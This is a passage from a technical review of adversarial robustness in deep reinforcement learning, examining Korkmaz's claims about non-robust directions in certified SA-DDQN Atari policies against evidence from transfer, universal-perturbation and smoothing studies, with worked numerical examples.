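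Suppose a short bridge is worth 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack, and a long bridge is worth 8 without an attack and 5 under the worst one. At $\alpha = 0.3$, an attack must leave the short bridge worth at least 3 and the long bridge at least 5.9, so an agent that chooses by these minimum values takes the long bridge. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the minimums are 8 for the short bridge and 7.4 for the long one, so the agent takes the short bridge. $\alpha$ determines how much return without an attack the agent will give up for safety.

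In deep reinforcement learning these values are unknown, so a second network estimates the return for each perturbation size and the algorithm picks a size for each state. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of $\alpha$ produced policies that were robust to a wide range of perturbation sizes and still did well without an attack. These policies did better than ones trained with fixed or randomly drawn sizes.

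The definition only guarantees that *some* policy adapted to the attack could earn the reward, and a policy at the start of training may be far from that good. Also, if the adversary doesn't expose the policy to the worst situations during training, training provides no evidence about how the policy would handle them, so the designer should still test the finished policy against a full-strength adversary.

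How often the problem arises depends on the size of the perturbations. At the sizes used for the simulated robots, PA-AD doesn't seem to have been too strong to learn from. Without an attack, policies trained against it scored slightly higher than ATLA's in all four tasks, for example 5,469 compared with 5,359 in Ant. In BankHeist, Sun and colleagues trained policies with A2C, a relative of A3C, against several adversaries. Without an attack, the policy's return was 1,228 after standard training, 1,076 after training against PA-AD, and 743 after training against a less damaging adversary that tried to change the action probabilities as much as possible.

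## Do correlated non-robust directions survive certified training?

In 2022, Korkmaz computed a perturbation on a standard Pong policy and added it to every frame seen by a policy trained with SA-DDQN. The SA-DDQN policy then scored as badly as if it had taken the worst possible action every time. Random noise of the same size reduced its performance by only about 2%. Korkmaz concluded that the two kinds of policy "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions". In 2024, using a different method, Korkmaz concluded that the unstable directions of certified policies are disjoint from those of standard ones. Both conclusions count against the defence, but they seem to contradict each other.

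### One direction for many frames

Most attacks on policies compute a new perturbation for every frame, so their success might depend on peculiarities of individual frames. Korkmaz therefore looks for correlated directions, meaning those that harm the policy in many different frames or also harm policies trained on other games or with other algorithms. Correlation suggests that a policy's weakness has a general cause, which Korkmaz takes to be non-robust features of the games.

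Korkmaz proves that such directions exist in a simple case. Suppose a policy gives each action $a$ the score $\langle w_a, s\rangle$, a weighted sum of the pixels in the frame $s$, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding $t\,w_b$ to the frame raises the score of action $b$ by $t\|w_b\|^2$ and the score of any other action $a$ by $t\langle w_a, w_b\rangle$. Neither amount depends on the frame, so the same perturbation favours $b$ everywhere. Korkmaz assumes that $\langle w_a, w_b\rangle < \alpha\|w_b\|^2$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, and that the best action always leads the others by less than $d$. Then

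$$t = \frac{2d}{(1-\alpha)\|w_b\|^2}$$

is enough to make the policy take $b$ in every frame. With $\|w_b\| = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, for example, $t$ is 0.4. The score of $b$ rises by 0.4 and every other score by less than 0.2, so $b$ overtakes any lead of up to 0.1.

With many pixels, a random perturbation of the same length is almost perpendicular to every weight vector, so it almost never changes the action. This part of the proof also requires a minimum lead and weight vectors of similar length. If $b$ earns nothing in many frames where the right action would earn a reward, $w_b$ is a high-sensitivity direction.

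However, neither the proposition nor Korkmaz's definition of a high-sensitivity direction limits the size of the perturbation. If training made every lead ten times larger without changing the weights, the perturbation would have to be ten times longer, but it would still do far more harm than random noise of the same length. The advantage over random noise, estimated earlier as 168 times for four frames of Pong, is 84 times for a single frame of 7,056 pixels, regardless of the lead. Even a very well defended policy would therefore normally have high-sensitivity directions by this definition, and its safety depends on how large a perturbation along them must be to do harm.

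Korkmaz tested whether deep networks behave like the linear policy by computing a direction in one random frame, scaling it to a fixed $\ell_2$ norm $\kappa$, and adding it to every frame of another episode. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Korkmaz chose $\kappa$ so that Gaussian noise of the same norm did little harm. The table gives the performance drop for standard policies, where a drop of 1 means the lowest possible score. The directions come from the elastic-net attack, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

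| Game | New direction for each frame | One direction, same game | One direction, another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

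In four of the six games, reusing one direction did clearly more damage than computing a new one for each frame. Korkmaz explains this for JamesBond, where the player has to jump over obstacles. The fixed direction kept pushing the policy towards one action that prevents it from jumping far enough, whereas the tailored perturbations caused a different mistake each time. Repeating the same mistake in a game can do more damage than making different ones. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes perturbations that an attacker computes once and adds to every frame as less effective than tailored ones, which is plausible for changing single actions but did not hold for the overall damage in these four games.

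Correlation within a game therefore seems well established for standard policies. In Pong, it also holds across four variants of the double DQN architecture. The evidence for correlation between games is weaker because the result depends on the attack. When Korkmaz used the Carlini-Wagner attack instead, directions from another game did less harm than Gaussian noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, but they reduced performance by more than 90% in RoadRunner and Pong.

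### A standard policy's perturbation against SA-DDQN

Korkmaz then added perturbations computed on standard policies to the observations of SA-DDQN policies. The figures are again performance drops.

| Game of the SA-DDQN policy | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.023 |
| Pong | 1.000 | 0.659 | 0.019 |
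| BankHeist | 0.758 | 0.241 | 0.061 |

For RoadRunner and Pong, the other game was CrazyClimber. An attacker who had never seen the defended policy, or even the game it plays, could therefore have reduced its performance by more than half in both games. This is serious evidence that certified training leaves old weaknesses in place, but how strong it is depends on the size of the perturbations, and Korkmaz gives no value for $\kappa$.

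SA-DDQN trains against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. The longest perturbation of a single frame that stays inside this ball changes all 7,056 pixels by the full amount, so its length is

$$\sqrt{7{,}056 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{255}\right)^2} = \frac{84}{255} \approx 0.33.$$

Any longer perturbation of one frame falls outside the ball, and a shorter one may too if it changes only a few pixels. For example, if 100 pixels are altered equally, the length limit is $10/255$, or about 0.04.

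Choosing $\kappa$ so that Gaussian noise is harmless doesn't guarantee that the perturbation stays inside the ball. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.01 per pixel caused no significant performance loss, even in undefended Atari policies. Noise that changes every pixel of one frame by 0.01 has a length of 0.84, which is two and a half times the maximum length of a perturbation inside the ball.

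The Pong result suggests that the perturbation was too large for the certificate to apply. Zhang and colleagues trained their SA-DDQN policy for Pong with a computed bound, and it had a certificate for every frame it visited. If Korkmaz's policy was equally well certified, no perturbation inside the ball could have changed any of its actions, yet the perturbation Korkmaz used made it lose the whole game. Korkmaz trained the policy separately, so it may have been less robust than Zhang's. In either case, the result doesn't contradict a certificate at 1/255, but it does show that a weakness of standard policies can remain where the certificate doesn't apply.

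To measure where the protection ends, Tekgul and Marchal downloaded Zhang and colleagues' defended policies for Pong and Freeway and attacked them with universal perturbations, which are the same for every frame. Their method records one episode and keeps only the frames where the choice of action matters most. Starting from no perturbation, it goes through these frames and, wherever the policy still takes its original action, adds the smallest further change that would alter it. It clips the result to the permitted size and repeats until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the frames. (*CIVA* (2026) describes another version, which averages the gradient over batches of recorded frames and takes a small step each time.) Computing the perturbation for Pong took about two minutes, but adding it to a frame takes almost no time, so the attacker can keep up with the game.

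The table gives the average returns over ten episodes. Each policy faced a perturbation computed on itself.

| Largest change per pixel | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Freeway, standard | Freeway, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 (2.6 brightness steps) | −19.8 | 21.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.02 (5.1 steps) | −20.0 | −20.6 | 0.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.05 (12.8 steps) | −20.0 | −20.6 | 2.2 | 21.1 |

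The defended policies keep their full return under perturbations two and a half times as large as those they trained against. In Pong, they lose almost all of this protection between perturbation sizes of 0.01 and 0.02, while in Freeway they keep it at 0.02 and lose only part of it at 0.05. A perturbation in one fixed direction can therefore still defeat a defended policy, but it has to be larger than one that defeats a standard policy. At 0.02 in Pong, the fixed perturbation did more damage to the defended policy than a gradient-sign attack computed separately for each frame, which left the policy with a return of −14.6.

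Tekgul and Marchal didn't test random noise on the defended policies at 0.02 or 0.05, so their results don't fully meet Korkmaz's definition of a high-sensitivity direction. In Freeway at 0.05, all five of their attacks reduced the defended policy's return to about 21, even though the attacks use different methods to compute perturbations. The attacks may simply push the policy into the same crude behaviour, such as moving forward regardless of the traffic.

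Korkmaz's experiment includes Gaussian noise as a control, but it is a weak one. Noise of length 0.5 spread over a whole frame changes each pixel by about 0.006, or one and a half brightness steps. If a sparse perturbation of the same length changes only 25 pixels, each changes by 0.1, or about 25 steps. The ball in Pong is only a few pixels, so the network might respond to a small cluster like this as it would to a second ball. A better control would shuffle the pixels of the harmful perturbation, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. If the shuffled version did as much damage, the cause would be a few large changes rather than a special direction.

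This matters most for the perturbations from other games. In RoadRunner, the direction from CrazyClimber harmed the SA-DDQN policy more than RoadRunner's own direction did, which is odd if these directions correspond to patterns that are useful in a particular game. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz's later summary of this work, adds that the visual similarity of two games doesn't predict how much damage a perturbation does when transferred between them. Korkmaz takes the transfer as evidence that different games contain correlated non-robust features. Another possible explanation is that convolutional networks are sensitive to certain textures whatever they have learned. Tekgul and Marchal cite a study by Co and colleagues that attacked image classifiers with procedurally generated noise patterns, used as universal perturbations, without access to the networks' internals.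 Testing such patterns on SA-DDQN policies would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Finding a certified policy's own directions

Transfer from a standard policy can reveal only the weaknesses that a certified policy shares with it. Korkmaz's 2024 method, RA-NLD (robustness analysis via non-Lipschitz directions), instead starts from the gradients of the policy under study.

For each visited state $s_i$, Korkmaz turns the Q-values into action probabilities with a softmax and computes the gradient of $-\log \pi(s, a^*(s_i))$ with respect to the observation $s$, at $s = s_i$. This gradient, $g_i$, points in the direction in which the probability of the currently preferred action falls fastest. Korkmaz then multiplies each gradient by its own transpose and averages the resulting matrices:

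$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top.$$

For a frame of 7,056 pixels, this matrix has about 50 million entries, each the average product of the gradients at two pixels. The last step is to find the matrix's top eigenvector, $\mathcal{G}_S$, which is the unit vector $z$ that maximizes the average of $(z \cdot g_i)^2$. This is the direction that best fits the gradients from all the states together. It has one number for each pixel, so Korkmaz can draw it as a picture of the screen.

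Take a screen with two pixels and two visited states, whose gradients are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The matrix is

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ -2 & 1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the top eigenvector is $(1, 0)$ and its eigenvalue is 4. Brightening the first pixel weakens the policy's choice in both states. But gradients of $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$ give exactly the same matrix, because squaring removes the sign. In that case, brightening the first pixel weakens the choice in one state and strengthens it in the other. A strong principal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that one fixed perturbation harms the policy in every state, which is what Korkmaz's 2022 experiments measured.

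To compare two sets of states, write $c_S(z) = z^\top \mathcal{L}(S)\, z$ for the average squared gradient that a unit direction $z$ captures in $S$. Korkmaz's feature correlation quotient is then

$$\Lambda(S', S) = \frac{c_S(\mathcal{G}_{S'})}{c_S(\mathcal{G}_S)}.$$

The numerator is the amount that the principal direction of $S'$ captures in $S$, and the denominator is the most that any direction can capture in $S$, so the quotient lies between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, suppose a second set of states has the principal direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. This direction captures $0.36 \times 4 + 0.64 \times 1 = 2.08$, so the quotient is $2.08/4 = 0.52$. A high quotient doesn't always mean the directions are alike, because if the matrix had 4 in both diagonal places, every direction would have a quotient of 1.

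Korkmaz first compared two ordinary runs of the same standard policy to see how much the principal direction varies by chance, then compared ordinary runs with runs on altered observations.

| Game | Second ordinary run | Carlini-Wagner attack | JPEG compression | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.906 | 0.266 |
| BankHeist | 0.836 | 0.284 | 0.388 | 0.095 |
| RoadRunner | 0.765 | 0.162 | 0.244 | 0.250 |
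| Pong | 0.493 | 0.041 | 0.493 | 0.085 |

In Freeway, two ordinary runs give nearly the same direction. In Pong, the direction from one run captures only about half of what the other run's direction captures, even though neither the policy nor the observations changed. A near-tie between the two largest eigenvalues can't explain this, because the direction with the second-largest eigenvalue would then also have a quotient near 1.

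One possible reason is that a few states dominate the matrix. Suppose that 99 states have gradients of length 1 along the first pixel, and one state has a gradient of length 10.1 along the second. Before averaging, the first pixel contributes 99 and the second about 102, so that one state determines the principal direction. A run that missed it would have the first pixel as its principal direction instead. This may be a greater problem for certified policies, because Korkmaz found that in two of the games their gradients vary much more in size from state to state than those of standard policies.

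### The maps of certified policies

Korkmaz reports that the principal directions of SA-DDQN policies are much more concentrated than those of standard policies and don't overlap with them on the screen. Korkmaz infers from this that correlated non-robust features persist after certified training, but in new places.

The evidence for this is a set of pictures for four games. Korkmaz defines the quotient in the same study but doesn't report its value for a standard policy against a certified one, which would have quantified "disjoint". In Pong, that value would mean little unless it were far below 0.49, the agreement between two ordinary runs. As with KMAP, there is also no comparison between two standard policies.

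The maps also don't show how strong the weakness is. Each eigenvector is scaled to length 1, so the map of a very steady policy looks as vivid as the map of a very fragile one. Suppose the matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ after standard training and $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 0.04)$ after certified training. The typical gradient has fallen from 2 to 0.1 at the first pixel and from 1 to 0.2 at the second. But the map would seem to show a new weakness at the second pixel, because the principal direction has moved there. Reporting the largest eigenvalues would help show how much the sensitivity has changed, although they also depend on the scale of the Q-values, which Korkmaz found that robust training inflates.

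A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to a frame, and a certificate guarantees that no change inside the ball alters the action. A map of gradients for a certified frame therefore shows where the policy's preference between actions is most sensitive, but not where an attacker could succeed. To find that out, one would have to add the principal direction to every frame at increasing sizes and record the return, as Korkmaz did with the transferred perturbations in 2022.

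Korkmaz also took the Fourier transform of the principal directions. The larger entries of the spectrum are spread more evenly for certified policies than for standard ones, and where a standard policy's spectrum stretches along one axis, the certified policy's stretches along the other. Korkmaz regards this as a consistent signature of adversarial training. It probably isn't evidence independent of the maps, because a pattern concentrated in a few pixels always has a broad spectrum (a single bright pixel has a perfectly flat one), and a tall, narrow pattern has a short, wide spectrum. The result also differs from Korkmaz's 2021 finding that the smallest successful perturbations of SA-DDQN policies concentrate at low frequencies. The two results needn't conflict, since a perturbation that changes an action has to cross a decision boundary, while a gradient only describes the policy's response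 near the original frame.

### Shared or disjoint?

Taken literally, "exact same" and "disjoint" can't both be right. But the experiments support weaker claims that can.

The 2022 experiments show that a standard policy's non-robust direction can harm a certified SA-DDQN policy, but it need not be the direction in which the certified policy is weakest. Suppose the certified policy's matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ and the standard policy's weakest direction is the first pixel. The certified policy's weakest direction is the second pixel, so the two maps would have nothing in common, but a large enough change to the first pixel could still alter the certified policy's action.

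A transferred direction can be far more harmful than noise even if it overlaps only slightly with the direction in which a policy is weakest. In 7,056 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/84$, or 0.012, with that weakest direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.2 would be about 17 times as effective, as long as the network is roughly linear. If one direction dominates the matrix, the feature correlation quotient is the square of the cosine, in this case 0.04. An overlap this small would transfer well enough to produce results like those of 2022, even though anyone comparing the maps, or even the quotients, would call the two directions unrelated.

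Tekgul and Asokan (2023) provide independent evidence from a different defence, RADIAL, in *FLARE*, a paper on identifying stolen policies. They compute universal perturbations, called masks, that change a policy's actions in most frames but don't have the same effect on separately trained policies. If a suspect policy takes the same actions as the original in most masked frames, it is probably a copy. To see whether a thief could escape detection, they trained copies further with RADIAL and measured how often the original and the altered copy agreed on masked frames. The table gives this rate of agreement for the copy's best-performing version and its final version.

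| Policy on which they computed the masks | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, standard | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pong, already trained with RADIAL | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| MsPacman, standard | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| MsPacman, already trained with RADIAL | 0.61 | 0.09 |

In Pong, robust training made the old masks useless for recognising the policy, but the robust policy's own masks kept working after further robust training. These results fit better with the directions changing than with them staying the same. The second row also serves as a control, because it makes it unlikely that further training with RADIAL changes every policy's masks.

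The agreement of 0.04 is also about what one would expect between unrelated policies. When Tekgul and Asokan computed masks without trying to make them specific to one policy, the agreement between DQN policies trained separately on Pong was 0.37 for the pair that played most alike and averaged 0.01 for the others. Robust training may therefore have changed the directions no more than retraining from new random weights would have.

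In MsPacman, the final version of the robust copy agreed with its original in only 9% of masked frames, but it had lost more than half of its performance, so it had become a different policy. Agreement also doesn't measure all the harm a mask can do. If a mask makes the original move up and the robust copy move down, and both moves are wrong, the copy is still fragile in the mask's direction. Tekgul and Asokan chose their masks because they did not transfer between policies, so they would have passed over the kind of direction Korkmaz found in 2022.

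The masks change pixels by up to 0.05, nearly 13 times the 1/255 limit that Oikarinen and colleagues used to train RADIAL's Atari policies. Like Tekgul and Marchal's results, they show that robust policies have correlated non-robust directions well outside the range of perturbations used in training, but they are not evidence against the protection within that range.

Korkmaz transferred perturbations only from standard policies to certified ones, and it would also be informative to transfer them from certified policies to standard ones. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of attacks on robot policies, cites findings that perturbations computed on adversarially trained image classifiers transfer to other networks significantly better than those computed on standard ones. It attributes this to robust training making a network rely more on features that different networks share. If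 the same is true of game-playing policies, perturbations along a certified policy's non-robust directions should also harm standard policies, and it would be wrong to call those directions "disjoint" from the standard policies' own. If the perturbations harm only certified policies, Korkmaz's claim that certified training creates new weaknesses becomes much stronger.

No other group appears to have published an RA-NLD analysis of any defence, and there seem to be no comparable maps or transfer results for WocaR-RL or CAR-DQN. The 2024 maps come from one researcher's work with one defence.

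### Features or mere sensitivity?

Korkmaz calls the surviving directions non-robust features, which implies that the policy has learned something useful from them. The main evidence comes from the standard policies of 2022. Korkmaz compared the action each policy took under the perturbation with the action it would have taken without it. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action. The share was 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% of the changes went to the two actions that move the player directly left. Korkmaz argues that a direction that pushes the policy towards one action across many frames is probably a pattern the policy uses to choose that action.

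The pattern of changes fits this explanation, but Korkmaz's linear example produces the same pattern. Adding $w_b$ favours $b$ in every frame, whether or not anything resembling $w_b$ appears in the game. For example, training could have left part of $w_b$ at its random starting values because the game's frames never vary in that direction, and the policy would then be sensitive to a direction that had never helped it.

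Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled photographs suggests a way to test this in Pong. For each recorded frame, a researcher would pick "up", "down" or "stay" at random, perturb the frame until the certified policy chose that movement, and store the perturbed frame with that movement as its label. The frame's original content would then carry no information about the label. A new network would be trained to predict these labels and would then play ordinary Pong. If it played better than a network trained on the same frames with shuffled labels, the perturbations must have contained patterns that help a policy choose its actions.

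This experiment is harder to run on a certified policy. No perturbation within the certified radius can change the action in a certified frame, so the researcher would have to use larger ones. If they were large enough to draw a faint Pong ball in a new position, the fresh network might learn from the ball, which is the feature a robust policy ought to use. The perturbations would therefore have to be too small to alter the visible objects, perhaps 0.02, the size that defeated the SA-DDQN policy in Pong.

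Another approach is to remove a principal direction $\mathcal{G}$ from every frame and train a new policy on the result. Replacing each frame $s$ with $s - (s \cdot \mathcal{G})\,\mathcal{G}$ deletes only that pattern. If the new policy learned more slowly or reached a lower return than one trained with a random direction removed, the pattern would have been useful. Finding no difference would prove little, because the network could replace one pattern out of thousands with a similar one.

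*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses how adversarial training affects the features a classifier learns, using a simplified network and structured data that contains both robust and non-robust features. At first the network learns some of the non-robust features, much as in standard training. Once these reach a certain strength, adversarial training stops them from growing, while the robust features continue to grow and eventually dominate. In this model, adversarial training leaves part of the weakness found in standard training and needn't create a new one. That would account for the transfer from standard policies to SA-DDQN at large perturbation sizes, but not for the new masks that Tekgul and Asokan found in Pong. The model also leaves out Q-values, whose errors and changing scale could make a policy sensitive to directions unrelated to features of the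 game.

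## What uneven sensitivity shows about a certified policy

Besides mapping where on the screen a policy is sensitive, Korkmaz measured in 2024 how much its sensitivity changes from frame to frame in RoadRunner, Pong and Freeway. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the certified SA-DDQN policy's sensitivity varied much more than the standard policy's. Korkmaz claims no such difference for Pong. The larger variation is why certified policies are called "spikier". Korkmaz describes the jumps as "extreme instability" and says they reveal problems with the safety guarantees of certified training.

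A certificate guarantees only that the action stays the same inside the perturbation ball, and a policy can satisfy that without being equally sensitive in every frame. Peaks in sensitivity could still be dangerous, because an attacker can wait for a fragile frame that random testing would miss. If one frame in 100 is fragile, a tester who checks 50 random frames has about a 60% chance of finding none. Whether the peaks threaten the guarantee depends on how high they are and how large the margins are in the same frames, and Korkmaz reports neither.

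### Peaks without a scale

For each frame, Korkmaz records the squared length of the gradient that is also used in the maps. The plot shows these values after standardisation, but Korkmaz doesn't explain how they were standardised. Researchers usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If Korkmaz had done this for each policy separately, both would have a variance of 1, so neither could vary more than the other. Dividing each policy's values by their own mean would fit the reported result better, and the plot would then show only relative variation. If both policies' values were on the same scale, the plot would also show the difference in size between them, and high peaks would be more worrying.

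Suppose that a standard policy has gradients of 9, 10 and 11 in three frames, and a certified policy has gradients of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. The standard deviation is 8% of the mean for the standard policy and 106% for the certified one. The certified policy's gradient varies far more relative to its mean, but its peak of 1.0 is only a tenth of the standard policy's mean. If the margins are similar, the standard policy is easier to attack in its least sensitive frame than the certified policy is in its most sensitive one.

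Squaring also exaggerates the peaks. In the certified series, the highest gradient is ten times each of the other two, but its square is 100 times each of their squares.

### Slope and margin

Even the absolute height of a peak wouldn't be enough, because a certificate limits how steeply the margin falls only relative to the margin's size. In a simple case, the observation is a single number, the policy chooses between two actions, and the margin falls at a constant rate (the slope) across the ball as the observation moves in the harmful direction. An attacker who can move the observation by up to 1/255 can lower the margin by at most the slope divided by 255. If that is less than the margin, the action can't change.

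With a softmax at temperature 1, which is what Korkmaz's published algorithm uses, a preferred action with margin $m$ has probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The gradient of its negative logarithm then has size

$$\frac{\text{slope}}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The table compares three states by this measure. The ball has a radius of 1/255, or about 0.0039.

| State | Margin | Slope | Worst loss of margin in the ball | Distance to a change of action | Gradient measure |
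|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 3.92 | 0.0100 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.1 | 20 | 0.078 | 0.0050 | 9.5 |
| C | 8 | 3,000 | 11.8 | 0.0027 | 1.0 |

A certificate can cover both A and B, because neither loses its whole margin. To change the action, an attacker would need to move the observation only half as far in B as in A, but the gradient measure makes B look 209 times as sensitive, and squaring raises the ratio to more than 40,000. In C, an attacker can change the action inside the ball, yet C scores only about a ninth as much as B. A plot of this measure would therefore highlight B, which is safe, more than C, which is vulnerable.

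The exponential in the denominator causes this. In a certified state, the slope is less than 255 times the margin, so the measure must be below $255m/(1+e^m)$. That limit is about 71 when the margin is 1.28, but only 0.12 when the margin is 10. A policy certified on every frame could have gradients that differ by a factor of hundreds, even if the ratio of slope to margin were the same in every state.

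The measure also depends on the scale of the Q-values. Doubling every Q-value doubles both the slope and the margin, so the policy's action stays the same for every possible observation. But it raises B's score to 18 and lowers A's to about 0.000004, so the ratio between them grows from 209 to more than four million. The inflated Q-values that Korkmaz found after robust training could therefore by themselves make a policy look spikier. How much this matters depends on the typical margin, since only larger margins cause the distortion. In the earlier Pong frame, where "up" led by 0.02, the measure is almost exactly half the slope, and it stays close to half as long as all the margins are well below 1.

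Where margins are large enough to matter, sensitivity will tend to peak in frames with small margins. These are often frames where the network's Q-values for its two best actions are almost equal, as when the ball in Pong is moving away. If those values are accurate, changing the action there reduces the return only slightly. But Q-values for actions the policy doesn't take are unreliable after robust training, so the only way to be sure is to change the action and measure the loss of return.

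With thousands of pixels, the length of the gradient is also a poor guide to how far an attacker can lower the margin. Korkmaz uses the Euclidean length, but an attacker who may change every pixel by 1/255 can lower the margin by 1/255 times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. For a gradient of length 1, that sum is 84 if the gradient is spread evenly over 7,056 pixels, but only 10 if it is spread evenly over 100. The maps of certified policies were more concentrated than those of standard policies, so at a peak of the same length, an attacker may be able to lower a certified policy's margin by less.

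### Why certified training might produce peaks

SA-DDQN's penalty may itself produce uneven slopes, because it stops decreasing once the preferred action leads by a small constant $c$ under the worst perturbation. With $c = 0.1$ and the earlier one-dimensional observation, the slope can rise to about 2,520 in a state with a margin of 10 before the penalty starts to reduce it, but only to 51 in a state with a margin of 0.3. Training therefore flattens the policy less where its margins are large. Standard training has no such penalty, so its slopes could be high everywhere and look more even.

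This explanation is an inference from the formula, and no published experiment seems to test it. Korkmaz's 2024 formula for the penalty also lacks the cut-off. If the policies in that study were trained without it, the explanation fails. A direct test would be to train several policies that differ only in $c$ and compare how much their slopes vary.

Another test would use policies with a limit on the slope itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, obtain such a limit by smoothing. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation many times and average the resulting Q-values. If the original Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, no smoothed Q-value can change faster than

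$$L = \frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

per unit of Euclidean distance. With a range of 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 8. Unlike SA-DDQN's penalty, the limit is the same in every frame, whatever the margin.

Smoothing has a cost, because averaging over more noise also brings the values of the best two actions closer together. The certified radius that Wu and colleagues prove for each state reflects both effects:

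$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q_1 - V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q_2 - V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right].$$

Here $\tilde Q_1$ and $\tilde Q_2$ are the smoothed values of the best and second-best actions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If values range from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, smoothed values of 0.80 and 0.78 give a radius of about 0.003, while 0.80 and 0.30 give 0.068. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if the smoothed values stayed the same, but in practice the gap between them shrinks.

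These radii are Euclidean and apply only to the smoothed policy, so a designer who deploys the original network instead has no certificate for it. The radii are also calculated from a finite sample of noise and an estimated range of Q-values, which makes the guarantee statistical, unlike one from a computed bound.

Wu and colleagues applied their method to nine training algorithms and found that, in Pong, certified radii vary between states in a regularly repeating pattern. The ball's movement back and forth plausibly explains this, since a wrong move matters most just before the ball arrives. Some unevenness may therefore come from the game. The game alone can't explain Korkmaz's result, because the standard and certified policies play the same one. But if the standard policy is highly sensitive all the time, the pattern might be visible only in the certified policy.

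Other policies could also be used for the comparison. Li and colleagues mention one that Nie and colleagues built in 2023 on SortNet, a network design that limits the slope everywhere. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to maximise the certified radius, whereas SA-DDQN trains for a ball of fixed size. If such policies were as unevenly sensitive as SA-DDQN, the cut-off would be an unlikely cause.

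### An attack inside the certified ball?

The peaks would matter much more if an attacker could use them inside the certified ball. In 2021, Korkmaz wrote that the Carlini-Wagner attack can overcome SA-DDQN within its certified bound. The evidence is the minimal perturbations whose spectra Korkmaz analysed for RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway.

A sound certificate rules out every attack inside the ball. If the claim is correct, either the perturbed frames had no certificate, or there was an error in the code for the attack or the certificate. The action certification rates that Zhang and colleagues published for their own policies show what share of frames had no certificate, so that an attack could not be ruled out.

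| SA-DDQN version | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with an attack in the inner step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with a computed bound | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |

Korkmaz doesn't say which version the attack defeated. If it was the one trained with an attack, it had no certificates in any game, so the result doesn't contradict any. If it was the one trained with a computed bound, about 16 in 1,000 frames in BankHeist and more than half in RoadRunner lacked a certificate, so a successful attack on some of these frames would be unsurprising.

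Freeway is harder to explain for the version trained with a bound, since its published rate is 1.000. Because that rate is rounded to three decimals, one frame in 2,000 could still be uncertified. More importantly, the rate applies only to the policy Zhang and colleagues trained and the frames it visited, and a policy retrained from scratch could have a lower rate. A mistake in the pixel scale would also make an attack appear to succeed when it hadn't, for example if its changes were measured on a different scale from the certificate.

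A researcher could easily check this by running the bound calculation on the same network for every frame in which the attack succeeded. The results would conflict only if the calculation proved the action safe in one of those frames, which would mean that one of the two programs had a bug. Korkmaz reports neither this check nor the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, so the claim doesn't show that a certificate failed.

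Even if the claim were correct, we could infer little about the score from it, because an attack may change a few actions without affecting the score. In BankHeist, none of the six attacks that Sun and colleagues tried at 1/255 lowered the SA-DDQN policy's average return by more than four points.

The same gap affects the finding about peaks, because Korkmaz (2024) doesn't say which version of SA-DDQN produced them. If it was the version trained with an attack, the spiky policies had no certificates, so their peaks aren't evidence about certified policies. If it was the version trained with a bound, unevenness doesn't seem to follow the certification rate. The published rate is 0.475 in RoadRunner and 1.000 in Freeway, yet both games showed the larger variation. Korkmaz claimed no difference for Pong, where the rate is also 1.000. Three games are too few to establish a pattern, and the rates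 come from another team's policies, but they give no reason to think a spiky plot indicates a weak certificate.

### When a small gradient is misleading

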